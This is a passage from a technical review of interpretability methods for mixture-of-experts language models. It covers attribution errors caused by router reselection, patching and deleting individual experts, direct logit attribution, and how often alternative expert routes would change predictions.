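| Attribution patching from t = 0 | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second-order correction, one step | 0.2 + ½ × 0 | 0.2 |
| Second-order correction, five steps | 5 × (0.2 / 5) | 0.2 |
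| Integrated Gradients | ∫₀¹ 0.2 dt | 0.2 |

All the gradient methods miss the jump of 2.0, from 1.1 to 3.1, at t = 0.5. Sampling more points does not help, because the methods record only the slope at each point. After the jump the model is running the new expert, but the slope is still 0.2.

Zhang and Wang suggest a reliability score, which is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A high score means the estimate may be bad. In this example the curvature is zero, so the score is also zero and the estimate looks safe, although it misses ten elevenths of the change. The score is good at detecting curvature, but it is only valid if the function has no jumps.

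The correct total is

f(1) − f(0) = ∫₀¹ f′(t) dt + the sum of the jumps

where f(t) is the answer score at point t. Xu and colleagues prove in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* that the multi-step second-order estimate approaches the integral alone as the number of steps grows. Jumps in opposite directions can cancel, so a path with many changes of expert may still have a small error overall.

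Keeping the first expert running throughout can avoid the problem. If its score continues along the same line, the change is 0.2, and Integrated Gradients computes it exactly. But this changes the question to what would happen if the router couldn't respond.

One could also add the jump to the credits, but would then have to decide which feature gets it. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* with models that score loan applications. Many of these models use decision trees, whose output jumps when an input passes a threshold. When the path crosses a threshold that involves only one feature, their method gives that feature the whole jump, as *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains.

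The same rule would work for a router if the experimenter changed only one expert's score, which would then get all of the 2.0. It is harder to apply to the token's vector, because a tie depends on the difference between two scores and nearly every number in the vector can affect that difference, so no single number crosses a threshold of its own. The experimenter can always divide the jump among the numbers so that the credits add up, but the shares depend on how they choose to divide it.

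### Integrated Gradients on OLMoE

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured how much of the score Integrated Gradients leaves unexplained in OLMoE-1B-7B. The model answered 60 questions from a public dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen attributed each generated token's logit to the tokens before it, starting from a baseline where all input vectors were zero.

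The unexplained share is the gap between the sum of the credits and the true change in score, divided by the true change. It can exceed 100 per cent if the sum overshoots the true change. For example, if the score rises by 2.0 but the credits add up to 4.4, the gap is 2.4 and the share is 120 per cent.

Nguyen either let the routers select experts again at every point on the path or kept the experts selected for the real input. In both cases, the gate weights could still change. The table shows the median unexplained share over the 60 questions.

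| Points on the path | Recomputed routing | Fixed routing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Fixing the routes reduced the unexplained share on all 60 questions at 50 points and on 57 of them at 200 points. Nguyen concludes that reselection is the main source of the error. In short trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, recomputed routing also gave large, unstable errors, and fixing the routes changed them substantially.

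However, jumps alone would not produce these numbers. As the number of points grows, the sampled slopes should settle on the integral, leaving only the jumps' contribution unexplained. Instead, the unexplained share more than doubled and then fell below its starting value. Even with routing fixed, which rules out changes of expert, 17 per cent was still unexplained at 200 points. Some of the error probably comes from slopes that vary too sharply for 200 samples to capture. In a separate test on a language model without this kind of reselection, Nguyen needed 2,048 points to reduce the unexplained share to 13 per cent. The comparison is still good evidence that reselection matters on OLMoE, but it is hard to say exactly how much.

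The credits were still useful for ranking the input tokens. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of credit, this ranking beat random orderings for 91 per cent of the generated tokens. When he started with the tokens hidden and revealed them in order, it beat random orderings for 78 per cent. A large unexplained share was only weakly associated with a worse ranking (correlations of −0.26 and −0.22).

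This makes sense because a ranking needs only roughly the right order of credits, and the missing part may not change that order much. But a random ordering is a weak baseline. The test also ranked input tokens, so it does not show that gradients can identify which router or expert mattered.

### Predicting what later routers will do

Xu and colleagues tried to estimate the missing part directly. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts per layer, and Gemma4-26B-A4B-it, which selects 8 of 128. They gave both models the same 158 multiple-choice questions. The answer score was the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the wrong option that had the highest logit in the normal run.

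Xu and colleagues turned an expert swap at up to three layers into a path by running both the original and the edited sets of experts at each of these layers and gradually blending from one output to the other. The swap itself therefore causes no jump. But the blended output changes the input to later routers, which may reach a tie between experts' scores and switch experts abruptly.

Their correction uses a simplified model of how these routers respond, which works as follows.

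1. Run the original prompt once and record every router's scores and the outputs of the candidate experts, including those that the router did not select. Also record the gradients that connect each expert's output to later router scores and to the answer score.
2. Work out how the swap changes the gate weights at the first edited layer.
3. Use the recorded outputs and gradients to predict how this changes the scores at the later routers.
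4. Apply each router's own selection rule to its predicted scores. If it selects a different expert, pass the effect of that change on to the routers after it. At each router, leave out the part that an ordinary gradient already includes.
5. Add up the predicted effects on the answer score.
6. Repeat the calculation with the later routers forced to keep their original experts, though not their original weights.
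7. Subtract the second result from the first, and add the difference to the one-step second-order estimate.

Suppose the second-order estimate for a swap is 0.10, and the simplified model predicts 0.15 with free routing and 0.09 with fixed routing. The difference of 0.06 is the predicted effect of letting later routers reselect, and adding it to the second-order estimate gives a corrected estimate of 0.16. Subtracting the fixed-routing result avoids counting the smooth part of the response twice. Xu and colleagues did not tune the correction on the measured effects it predicts.

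The table gives the average error in logits over 13 interventions per question. The first column of numbers is the error from predicting that the swap has no effect, which equals the average size of the effect.

| Model and question set | Predict no change | Attribution patching | Second-order, five steps | With the correction | Reduction from five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.122 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 60% |
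| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.019 | 63% |
| Qwen3.6, HLE | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 62% |
| Gemma4, MMLU-Pro | 0.300 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.060 | 47% |
| Gemma4, SuperGPQA | 0.226 | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.041 | 43% |
| Gemma4, HLE | 0.276 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 22% |

On Qwen, curvature and extra steps barely improved on ordinary attribution patching, while the correction reduced the remaining error by 60 to 63 per cent. On Gemma, the correction reduced it by 22 to 47 per cent. The smallest gain, on Gemma's HLE questions, is also the least certain, at 0.015 logits with a standard error of 0.009.

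Better estimates also helped to find the interventions with the largest effects. On 24 of the questions, Xu and colleagues measured the effects of 32 combinations of swaps and checked how many of the five largest each method found. On Qwen, the five-step estimate found 63 per cent and the corrected one found 79 per cent. On Gemma, the figure rose from 78 to 83 per cent, but the uncertainty was nearly as large as the gain.

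On a subset of the combined swaps, sampling slopes at 20 steps instead of 5 barely reduced the average error, from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen and from 0.115 to 0.113 on Gemma. This would be expected if most of the error comes from jumps.

### Fixing the later routes

To test that explanation, Xu and colleagues reran the 32 combinations in the real models while making the later routers keep their original experts. The five-step estimate's average error fell from 0.0553 to 0.0002 on Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 on Gemma, and the error fell on every question.

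The swaps still had large effects with the later routes fixed. The average size of the effect was 91.2 per cent of its previous value on Qwen and 92.8 per cent on Gemma. Reselection therefore makes little difference to the size of the effects, which at first seems to contradict the finding that it is responsible for nearly all of the error.

The answer is that reselection makes some effects larger and others smaller, and these changes largely cancel in the average. An invented example with two swaps gives numbers close to the averages for Qwen:

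| | First swap | Second swap | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect with later routes free | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Effect with later routes fixed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The average effect with fixed routes is 91 per cent of the average with free routes. A gradient method that predicts 0.10 for both swaps is exactly right if the later routes stay fixed, but if they are free it is wrong by 0.06 on average, which is more than half of a typical effect.

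The measurements fit this explanation. The effect of a combination differed between free and fixed routes by an average of 0.058 on Qwen and 0.123 on Gemma, very close to the errors of the five-step estimate. The router in at least one later layer changed its choice of experts in 91.5 per cent of the combinations on Qwen and 83.5 per cent on Gemma.

The 91.2 per cent compares the average sizes of two sets of effects, and gives little information about how much reselection changed any one effect. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that routing accounts for only 8.8 per cent of the effect on Qwen, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages this way.

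Xu and colleagues swapped experts at only three layers of each model, at the final position of the prompt, and measured only the scores of two fixed answer tokens on multiple-choice questions. Their correction uses expert outputs recorded on the original run, so it may be less accurate when an intervention changes the experts' inputs a lot.

Numerical precision also seems to matter. The main experiments used 32-bit numbers. In earlier measurements on the MMLU-Pro questions with a 16-bit format, the correction reduced the error by only about 6 per cent on Qwen and 14 per cent on Gemma. Xu and colleagues do not establish how well the method would work at lower precision.

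The correction is also slower than the experiment it is meant to replace. On Qwen, running all 32 combinations directly took 2.3 seconds. The correction took 67 seconds to prepare for each prompt, plus 44 seconds to calculate the second-order estimates. Testing more swaps on the same prompt would spread the preparation time across them, but the second-order estimates alone take about 19 times as long as running the swaps on Qwen, and about 5 times as long on Gemma. For now, running a particular swap is a better way to find its effect in these models.

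## Can a restored answer be credited to a single expert?

To find where a language model recalls a fact, researchers often use causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They corrupt the model's information about the subject of a sentence, restore one internal value and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. In a mixture-of-experts model, restoring a layer's whole output restores the contributions of several experts at once, so the recovery alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

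### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. They then ran the model with the same noise but restored one clean value, at one token and one layer, and measured the rise in the probability of the right answer. They call this rise the indirect effect of the restored value.

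In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the whole vector at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

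A restored value can also get credit for what later components do. When Meng and colleagues kept the feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted state, restoring values in the lowest layers no longer raised the score. Those values had raised it only because later blocks processed them.

GPT-2 XL has one feed-forward block per layer, so a restored answer can be credited to that block. Qwen3-30B-A3B replaces the block with 128 experts and adds up the outputs of eight for each token, so the credit may be shared among several experts.

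### Splitting a layer's output among its experts

Lu and colleagues applied causal tracing to the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and to Mixtral-8x7B, using the logit difference as the score. For each model, they collected 256 facts on which the clean score was at least 1.0 and noise lowered it by at least 0.5. They used 128 of these facts (the discovery set) to choose a layer and an expert, and the other 128 (the validation set) to test the choice.

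They first restored the clean output of each layer's experts in turn, always at the final token of the prompt. On the discovery facts, this led them to choose layer 44 in Qwen3 and layer 19 in Mixtral. They then split the layer's output. If c_e(x) is expert e's output multiplied by its gate weight, or zero if the router did not select the expert, the expert's update is

δ_e = c_e(clean) − c_e(corrupted)

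The layer's output is the sum of its experts' contributions, so the difference between its clean and corrupted outputs is the sum of δ_e over all the experts that the router selected in either run, which is between 8 and 16 experts in Qwen3. One expert might account for the whole rescue, or each might contribute a little, and some might lower the score while others raise it by more. To find out, Lu and colleagues added a single δ_e to the layer's output in the corrupted run.

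Among the experts active on at least 64 of the discovery facts, they chose the one with the highest average rescue. On the validation facts, they compared its rescue with that of other experts the router had selected in the same layer of the clean run. They call the difference the expert's specificity.

| Average over 128 validation facts | Qwen3, layer 44, expert 69 | Mixtral, layer 19, expert 6 |
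|---|---|---|
| Rescue from the whole layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Rescue from the expert alone | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| Specificity | 0.400 | −0.175 |
| 95% interval for specificity | 0.276 to 0.533 | −0.284 to −0.072 |

### One expert in Qwen3

Expert 69 alone provided 51 per cent of the layer's rescue in Qwen3, and the effect seems to depend on the particular fact. When Lu and colleagues added the expert's update from a different fact, the average rescue was −0.032. The patch therefore does more than make a damaged vector resemble an undamaged one. Most of the rescue, 0.394 of the 0.463, came from raising the logit of the right answer, and the rest came from lowering the logit of the wrong answer.

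Lu and colleagues also repeated the selection with five random splits of the facts and five thresholds for how often an expert had to be active, and they chose expert 69 all 25 times. Its rescue was above 1.0 for places of work, headquarters and countries, but close to zero for genres and athletes' positions. There were only five to seven facts of each kind, so these results support little more than the conclusion that the expert helps mainly when the answer is a place.

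A stronger router weight does not explain expert 69's advantage, because it led the active expert with the most similar clean gate weight by 0.459. Its patches also tended to be longer vectors. When Lu and colleagues shortened the longer patch in each pair to the length of the other, the lead fell to 0.188, so more than half of it came from length. A long vector may be what the expert supplies, so counting length isn't an error, but expert 69 stands out less when the lengths are equal.

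Lu and colleagues could rank all the active experts by importance on 115 facts, and expert 69 came first on only 53 of them.

"Restored" is also a somewhat too strong word here. In a separate test on the same facts, noise of the standard strength lowered the score by an average of 5.7 logits. Patching the whole layer recovered about 16 per cent of that loss, and patching expert 69 recovered about 8 per cent. Patching expert 69 never made the right answer the model's top choice.

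Lu and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, whereas Meng and colleagues found the main effect of feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. So Expert 69 may help turn a fact the model has already recalled into the right word. Lu and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have found where the model stores the fact.

### Two experts in Mixtral

Mixtral runs only two experts per token, so when the router selects expert 6, the only possible control is its partner. On the 83 validation facts where the router selected expert 6 in the clean run, the expert's specificity was −0.081. Its average over all 128 facts was −0.175, so it must have been about −0.35 on the other 45. The router had not selected expert 6 on those 45 facts, so the expert had no clean contribution to restore, while the control did. Those facts account for about 70 per cent of the total shortfall.

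The selection rule also limits what this result can show. The router makes 256 selections over 128 facts, so at most four of Mixtral's eight experts can be active on 64 or more facts. If one expert contributed most to the restored answer on each fact, but that expert differed from fact to fact, the method would miss it. The result shows that expert 6 is not generally better than its partner, but it doesn't show that no single expert matters.

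Lu and colleagues then added the updates of both experts from the clean route, which rescued 0.461, about as much as the whole layer. They also compared this pair with eight random pairs of experts for each fact, and it did better by 0.303 (95% interval 0.217 to 0.385). They conclude that the effect belongs to the routed set and cannot be credited to the chosen expert.

However, the random pairs are weak competitors. On the 58 facts where the noise did not change the route, the other six experts were inactive in both runs, so all their updates were zero. There are 27 alternative pairs. Fifteen of them contain only inactive experts and do nothing, and the other 12 contain one of the two routed experts and one inactive one. If rescues simply add up, the average alternative recovers 6/27, or 22 per cent, of what the real pair recovers. The real pair would then win by 78 per cent of its own rescue,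 about 0.36, whatever the experts had computed. The measured 0.303 is not far from this. (It gives equal weight to each kind of fact, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.)

Lu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison on the 70 facts where the noise changed the route, using only pairs of experts that had been active in at least one of the runs. The clean pair beat the average alternative by 0.176. Restoring the two clean experts thus helped more than restoring one of them and removing an expert that the noise had brought in.

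Even so, this doesn't show that the two experts work together. Lu and colleagues found no evidence, and don't claim to have any, that the pair achieves more than the sum of its members. Each expert may simply contribute part of the effect.

If two experts' separate effects do not sum to their joint effect, there are several ways to divide the credit. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for choosing which experts to delete, approximates the Shapley value, which averages what an expert adds over every order in which the experts could be added. Suppose expert A alone rescues 0.10, expert B alone 0.20 and both together 0.46. A adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes second, so it gets 0.18, and B gets 0.28. The shares sum to 0.46, but calculating them requires states that Mixtral's router never produces, in which only one of the two experts contributes.

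### What a clean update brings with it

Lu and colleagues worked out an expert's contribution to each run under that run's own route. But the clean and corrupted runs may have different routes, so there are four kinds of update:

| Clean run | Corrupted run | What adding δ_e does |
|---|---|---|
| selected | selected | corrects the expert's output and gate weight |
| selected | not selected | adds the expert's whole clean contribution |
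| not selected | selected | removes the expert's corrupted contribution |
| not selected | not selected | nothing |

In the second row, the patch restores both the expert's computation and the clean router's selection of that expert. This was common in Mixtral, where the noise replaced one of the two selected experts on 61 of the 128 facts and both on 9, so 79 of the 256 clean selections were missing from the corrupted route.

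Suppose an expert has a gate weight of 0.3 in the clean run and is not selected in the corrupted run. At full weight, its output would raise the score by 5 on the clean input vector and by 3 on the corrupted one. The patch adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Selecting the expert in the corrupted run with the same weight would alone add 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so the selection could get credit for 0.9 and the better input for the remaining 0.6. But if the input is restored first, it adds nothing because the expert is still off, and the selection then gets credit for the full 1.5.

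Lu and colleagues never ran an unselected expert on the corrupted vector, so their measurements cannot separate these parts. Expert 69's score may therefore include some credit for the router. Comparing it with other experts from the clean route doesn't remove the problem, because these controls could also bring back the clean selection, though perhaps less often. Matching experts by their clean gate weights doesn't help either, because two experts with equal clean weights may differ in whether the corrupted run used them.

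The patch can also create a state that no router would produce. In Mixtral, the weights of the two selected experts add up to 1. If the clean run used an expert with a weight of 0.4 and the corrupted run did not, adding that expert's update means that three experts contribute, with a total weight of 1.4.

Lu and colleagues state that their results hold only under fixed routing. To test the router's role, an experiment would change its scores and let it select experts again. Du and colleagues did this by copying router scores between solutions, which changed the selected experts in 49 to 63 of 64 cases in three of the models.

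### Removing experts instead of restoring them

Removing an expert from a clean run tests whether the model needs it, which restoring the expert does not. Sometimes removing a single expert has a large effect. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a test with the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Setting the weights of one expert in layer 6 to zero reduced the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. This was one of the largest effects the researchers found, and they had deliberately chosen the expert with the highest gate weight.

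Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, removed whole sets of experts. They asked Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air difficult factual questions in many languages and found questions that the model answered correctly in only some languages. For each question, they selected at most 25 experts that had higher gate weights in the languages where the answer was right.

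These experts were removed by lowering each one's router score to the lowest in its layer. The next-ranked experts could then take their places, and the model rescaled the weights. Removing only about 20 of the model's roughly 6,000 experts made it lose the right answer in over 40 per cent of cases. Removing experts chosen for a different question also caused some failures, so not all of the original failures were due to losing knowledge of the particular fact.

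In the remaining cases, nearly 60 per cent, the models still gave the right answer with replacement experts running. Bandarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the models store knowledge redundantly across many experts.

Their search could not have found expert 69. They excluded the last six of Qwen3's 48 layers, including layer 44, because those layers mostly prepare the output. They also excluded experts that had high weights on many questions, reasoning that such experts probably do something more general than recall one fact. Lu and colleagues instead required an expert to be active on at least half of the facts. The two studies are compatible, but "the expert responsible for a fact" means something different in each.

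### Adding up contributions

A cheaper method, direct logit attribution, needs only one ordinary run. The model turns its final vector into logits by multiplying it by a matrix with one column for each possible next token. The final vector is a sum of contributions, so one can multiply each contribution by the column for a given token and treat the result as that component's share of the logit. For expert i and token t, the share is

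A = LN(g_i · E_i(x)) · W_t

where g_i is the gate weight, E_i(x) is the expert's output, W_t is the token's column and LN is a linear approximation of the final normalisation step. The router adds no vector of its own, so its share is always zero. Everything that follows from selecting and weighting an expert goes to the expert.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used this method to test descriptions of experts. A language model first wrote a one-sentence description of each expert, based on texts on which the expert made large contributions. The language model then wrote new sentences to fit the description. Each sentence had a trigger word, at which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

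Herbst and colleagues tested ten random experts in each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE, with 20 sentences per expert. They ranked all the experts in the layer by their shares of the target word's logit. In most cases, the tested expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On control sentences they had written for other experts in the same layer, the tested expert had almost no share, and the router had not selected it in 80 per cent of cases.

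These results are good evidence that the descriptions predict when the router will select an expert, but weaker evidence about what the expert does. OLMoE runs 8 of 64 experts per token, and the other 56 have a share of zero, so any selected expert that raises the target's logit at all is in the top eight. The control figure is also weak evidence on its own, since an expert picked at random would be unselected 87.5 per cent of the time. The evidence comes from the contrast with the matching sentences, on which the router consistently selected the expert.

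A one-sentence description of an expert may also be too simple. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that no single concept captures when a router selects an expert, and it combines several features to describe each expert.

Herbst and colleagues call their test causal, but they didn't change anything in the model. Suppose an expert adds 2.0 to the logit of "room", and a later attention head reads that contribution and subtracts 1.6. Direct logit attribution gives the expert 2.0 and the head −1.6, which correctly add up to 0.4. But deleting the expert lowers the logit by only 0.4, because the head then has nothing to subtract. The shares divide up the logit that the model produced, but they don't predict the effect of removing a component.

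This can happen in real models. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which six attention heads in a later layer removed about 91 per cent of what one early head had written. Direct logit attribution still credited the early head with a large share of the logit on some prompts. That share stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head cannot have been using the prompt to find the answer.

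McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two kinds of measurement throughout a 7-billion-parameter model. They call a layer's share of the logit its direct effect, and the result of replacing its output its total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers partly made up for the loss. One would expect it to be larger, since removing a layer may also disrupt others that depend on it.

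In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this compensation is often present before anyone removes anything. In four models without routers, they gradually weakened a signal that helps the model judge whether a statement is true. Of 81 later components that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it in proportion to its strength, like the attention head in the example above, and 16 reinforced it. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which can make it look as if the model had repaired itself.

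The two methods are therefore more likely to agree for experts near the end of a model, where few components are left to respond. McGrath and colleagues found a closer match in the late layers. Expert 69 is in layer 44 of 48, so its share of the logit would probably be a fair guide to the effect of removing it under fixed routing. Most of the model comes after the experts that Herbst and colleagues tested in layer 4 of OLMoE, so the methods are less likely to agree there. Herbst and colleagues recommend checking the descriptions by ablating experts.

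## How often would another route have given the same answer?

In the two-expert example, the router is a pure switch because B adds exactly as much to the answer score as A does. Real experts rarely match exactly. How close a real router comes to being a switch depends on whether the layer's output, the model's loss or its answer has to stay the same.

The loss at a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the loss rises by about 0.105 nats.

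If two routes give the same layer output, everything the model computes afterwards is also the same. Routes with different outputs can still have the same loss, because later layers may not respond to the difference. But the same loss does not guarantee the same answer, or the reverse, as two invented cases illustrate:

| Probability of the right token and its strongest rival | With another route | Loss | Top choice |
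|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.05 | 0.60 and 0.20 | rises by 0.41 | same |
| 0.30 and 0.25 | 0.30 and 0.40 | unchanged | different |

Benchmark accuracy is an even coarser measure, because a model can get different questions right and still have the same score. *HDA-MoE* (2026) describes a system that lowers the routing scores of experts on busy hardware, so some tokens go to other experts. With three versions of this change, Mixtral's accuracy on school maths problems went from 63.2 per cent to between 64.1 and 64.2 per cent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it went from 42.1 per cent to between 43.9 and 45.1 per cent.

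The highest of these HumanEval scores is a net gain of five problems, but many more answers than that could have changed. The designers also tuned the penalties to balance speed against quality. The results therefore show that some changes of route are harmless, but not that most are.

### Removing experts

Engineers who want a smaller model often delete the experts that seem least useful. Engmann and colleagues tested four statistics as guides to this choice: how often the router selects an expert, its average gate weight when selected, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary.

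They tested each statistic at five layers of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. For each combination, they sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text. At each position they deleted the active expert with the highest value of the statistic and measured the rise in loss, then did the same for the active expert with the lowest value. If the statistic measured importance, deleting the high-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more.

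None of the 60 combinations met the paper's standard, which required two significance tests to agree after a correction for the number of comparisons. The average difference was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, and its sign varied from layer to layer. The variability of activations at Qwen's last layer came closest, with a difference of 0.222 that passed a t-test but not a rank-based test.

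As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by their gate weights at the token they were testing. This gave a difference of 0.231 at OLMoE's last layer, which they take as evidence that their method can detect a real effect. But the control's p-value on the rank test was 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01, so it would also fail if it had to pass both tests at that threshold. The contrast between the control and the four statistics is therefore less clear than they suggest. With only 200 positions per test, the tests could also have missed small effects in either group.

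They attribute the lack of a reliable predictor to redundancy. If deleting almost any expert in a layer does little harm, it hardly matters which statistic one uses to choose it. To test this, they deleted OLMoE's active experts in order of gate weight, starting with the highest, at 500 positions per layer. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, at four of the six layers they tested.

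| Experts deleted, out of 8 | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 nats in loss multiplies the probability of the right token by 0.92, and a rise of 0.431 multiplies it by 0.65. At layer 15, deleting one expert does about as much damage as deleting seven at layer 9. Engmann and colleagues did not test layers 10 to 14, so it isn't clear where the redundancy ends.

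Deleting one expert also changed the layer's output 41 times as much at layer 15 as at layer 0. The change grew by a similar factor in Qwen, but the damage was not concentrated in its last layer in the same way. A larger change in a layer's output therefore does not always mean a larger change in the loss.

These results show that OLMoE can often do without most of a layer's experts, but not that it would do equally well with other experts, because Engmann and colleagues deleted experts without replacing them. Suppose expert A adds 0.1 to the answer score and B, the alternative, would subtract 2.0. Deleting A lowers the score by only 0.1, but replacing it with B lowers the score by 2.1. In the original two-expert example, deletion lowers the score by 2.0 and replacement leaves it unchanged. Deleting an expert can therefore have a smaller or larger effect than taking another route, so one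 can't infer the second effect from the first.

The weights on the remaining experts can also distort such tests. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports the effect of turning off half of the experts and setting the other weights by a different rule from the one used in training. OLMoE's loss rose by an average of 0.456 nats per layer, or 7.3 nats over its 16 layers, and configurations with mismatched rules scored near chance on a multiple-choice test. Ali and colleagues found a much smaller penalty for the wrong rule, so the penalty seems to depend on how researchers remove the experts. Engmann and colleagues left the other weights unchanged, which fits OLMoE's training.

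### What a small average can hide

When seven of the eight experts at layer 15 were deleted, the median rise in loss was less than 0.02 nats, so the deletion made almost no difference or even helped at half or more of the positions. But at one position in twenty, the loss rose by at least 2.633 nats, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

The pattern was similar at layer 0, where the average rise was only 0.028 nats. The rise was at least 0.433 nats at each of the worst-affected 5 per cent of positions, so they contributed at least 0.022 nats to that average. The other 95 per cent therefore averaged no more than about 0.007 nats.

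The average change can also be small because increases and decreases in the loss cancel. If changing the route raises the loss by 1.0 at one token and lowers it by 1.0 at another, the average change is zero, even though the route mattered at both tokens.

So even when the average difference is small, the router may make a large difference on a few tokens, and those tokens may determine whether the model solves a problem.

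### Trying other routes

Yoon and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing routes instead of deleting experts. They used four models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that selects 4 of 32 experts. Each model wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, and the researchers kept one correct solution per problem. They then tested other routes at each token.

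1. Take the 32 experts with the highest router scores at one layer.
2. Add random noise to their scores and select as many experts as the model normally uses.
3. Recompute the gate weights, run the rest of the model and record the probability of the next token in the correct solution.
4. Repeat this to get 32 alternative routes, and compare them with the router's own choice.

The table groups tokens by the average probability that the alternative routes gave to the next token. The results are for the last layer of Qwen3 on 100 problems.

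| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability with alternative routes | above 90% | 50 to 90% | 50% or less |
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's route was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On confident tokens, the router is close to what work on causation calls a switch, because it changes the route but usually not the answer. The 32 alternatives give the next token an average probability above 90 per cent, so at least 26 of them must give it more than 50 per cent, which makes it the model's top choice. If seven gave it 50 per cent or less, the average could not exceed 89.1 per cent, even if the other 25 gave it 100.

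The router often picks the best route on these tokens, so its choices track usefulness to some extent. But the best route is only 0.2 percentage points better, so choosing well makes little difference.

On fragile tokens, the choice of route matters much more. The best route raises the probability of the next token by 20.4 percentage points, but the router picks it only 0.8 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the 33 routes would find it 3 per cent of the time.

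On fragile tokens, the router seems to do about as well as a random choice among the routes compared. Its route was among the top ten for 36.7 per cent of these tokens, slightly more than the 30 per cent expected by chance. Yoon and colleagues also found that the probability under the router's route closely follows the average under the alternatives.

The gap of 20.4 points also depends on hindsight, because the researchers picked the best route after seeing how well each one predicted the next token. Suppose the 33 routes had the same average quality but their results on each token varied at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best route would still tend to beat the average by about 20 points, even though no router could have predicted which one that would be. The gap is therefore good evidence that the route affects the prediction on fragile tokens, but weaker evidence that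 the router made an avoidable mistake.

Yoon and colleagues found similar patterns in other layers and models. The gap on fragile tokens was 11.4 points at Qwen3's first layer and 12.8 at a middle layer. At the last layers of the other models, it ranged from 11.8 points in GPT-OSS to 24.9 in DeepSeek. Confident tokens were less common in OLMoE, at 52.5 per cent. In DeepSeek, the router's route was the best on only 4.6 per cent of confident tokens, though the routes again barely differed on those tokens.

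The alternative routes contain only highly ranked experts and may share many of them with the original route, so they are not a random sample of all possible routes. Experts with low scores might do much worse. Yoon and colleagues also changed the route at only one layer at a time. Many small changes to the route can add up to a large effect, as they did when Ali and colleagues removed half of the experts in every layer of OLMoE.

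These results also don't show how often the final answer to a problem would change. At the rate in the table, a solution of 1,000 tokens contains about 69 fragile tokens. Changing one of them could lead to a mistake, or to the same answer by a different argument. To find out, one would have to let the model finish the solution after each change.

### Why the router misses better routes

Yoon and colleagues argue that the cause lies in training. For a selected expert j, the gradient of the loss C with respect to its router score is

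∂C/∂s_j = g_j · ∇C · (E_j(x) − h)

where g_j is the gate weight, E_j(x) is the expert's output, h is the layer's output and ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Training therefore raises the score of an expert if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss.

An unselected expert never runs, so the gradient contains no information about what it would have added. Training improves the weights on the current route without testing whether another route would have been better.

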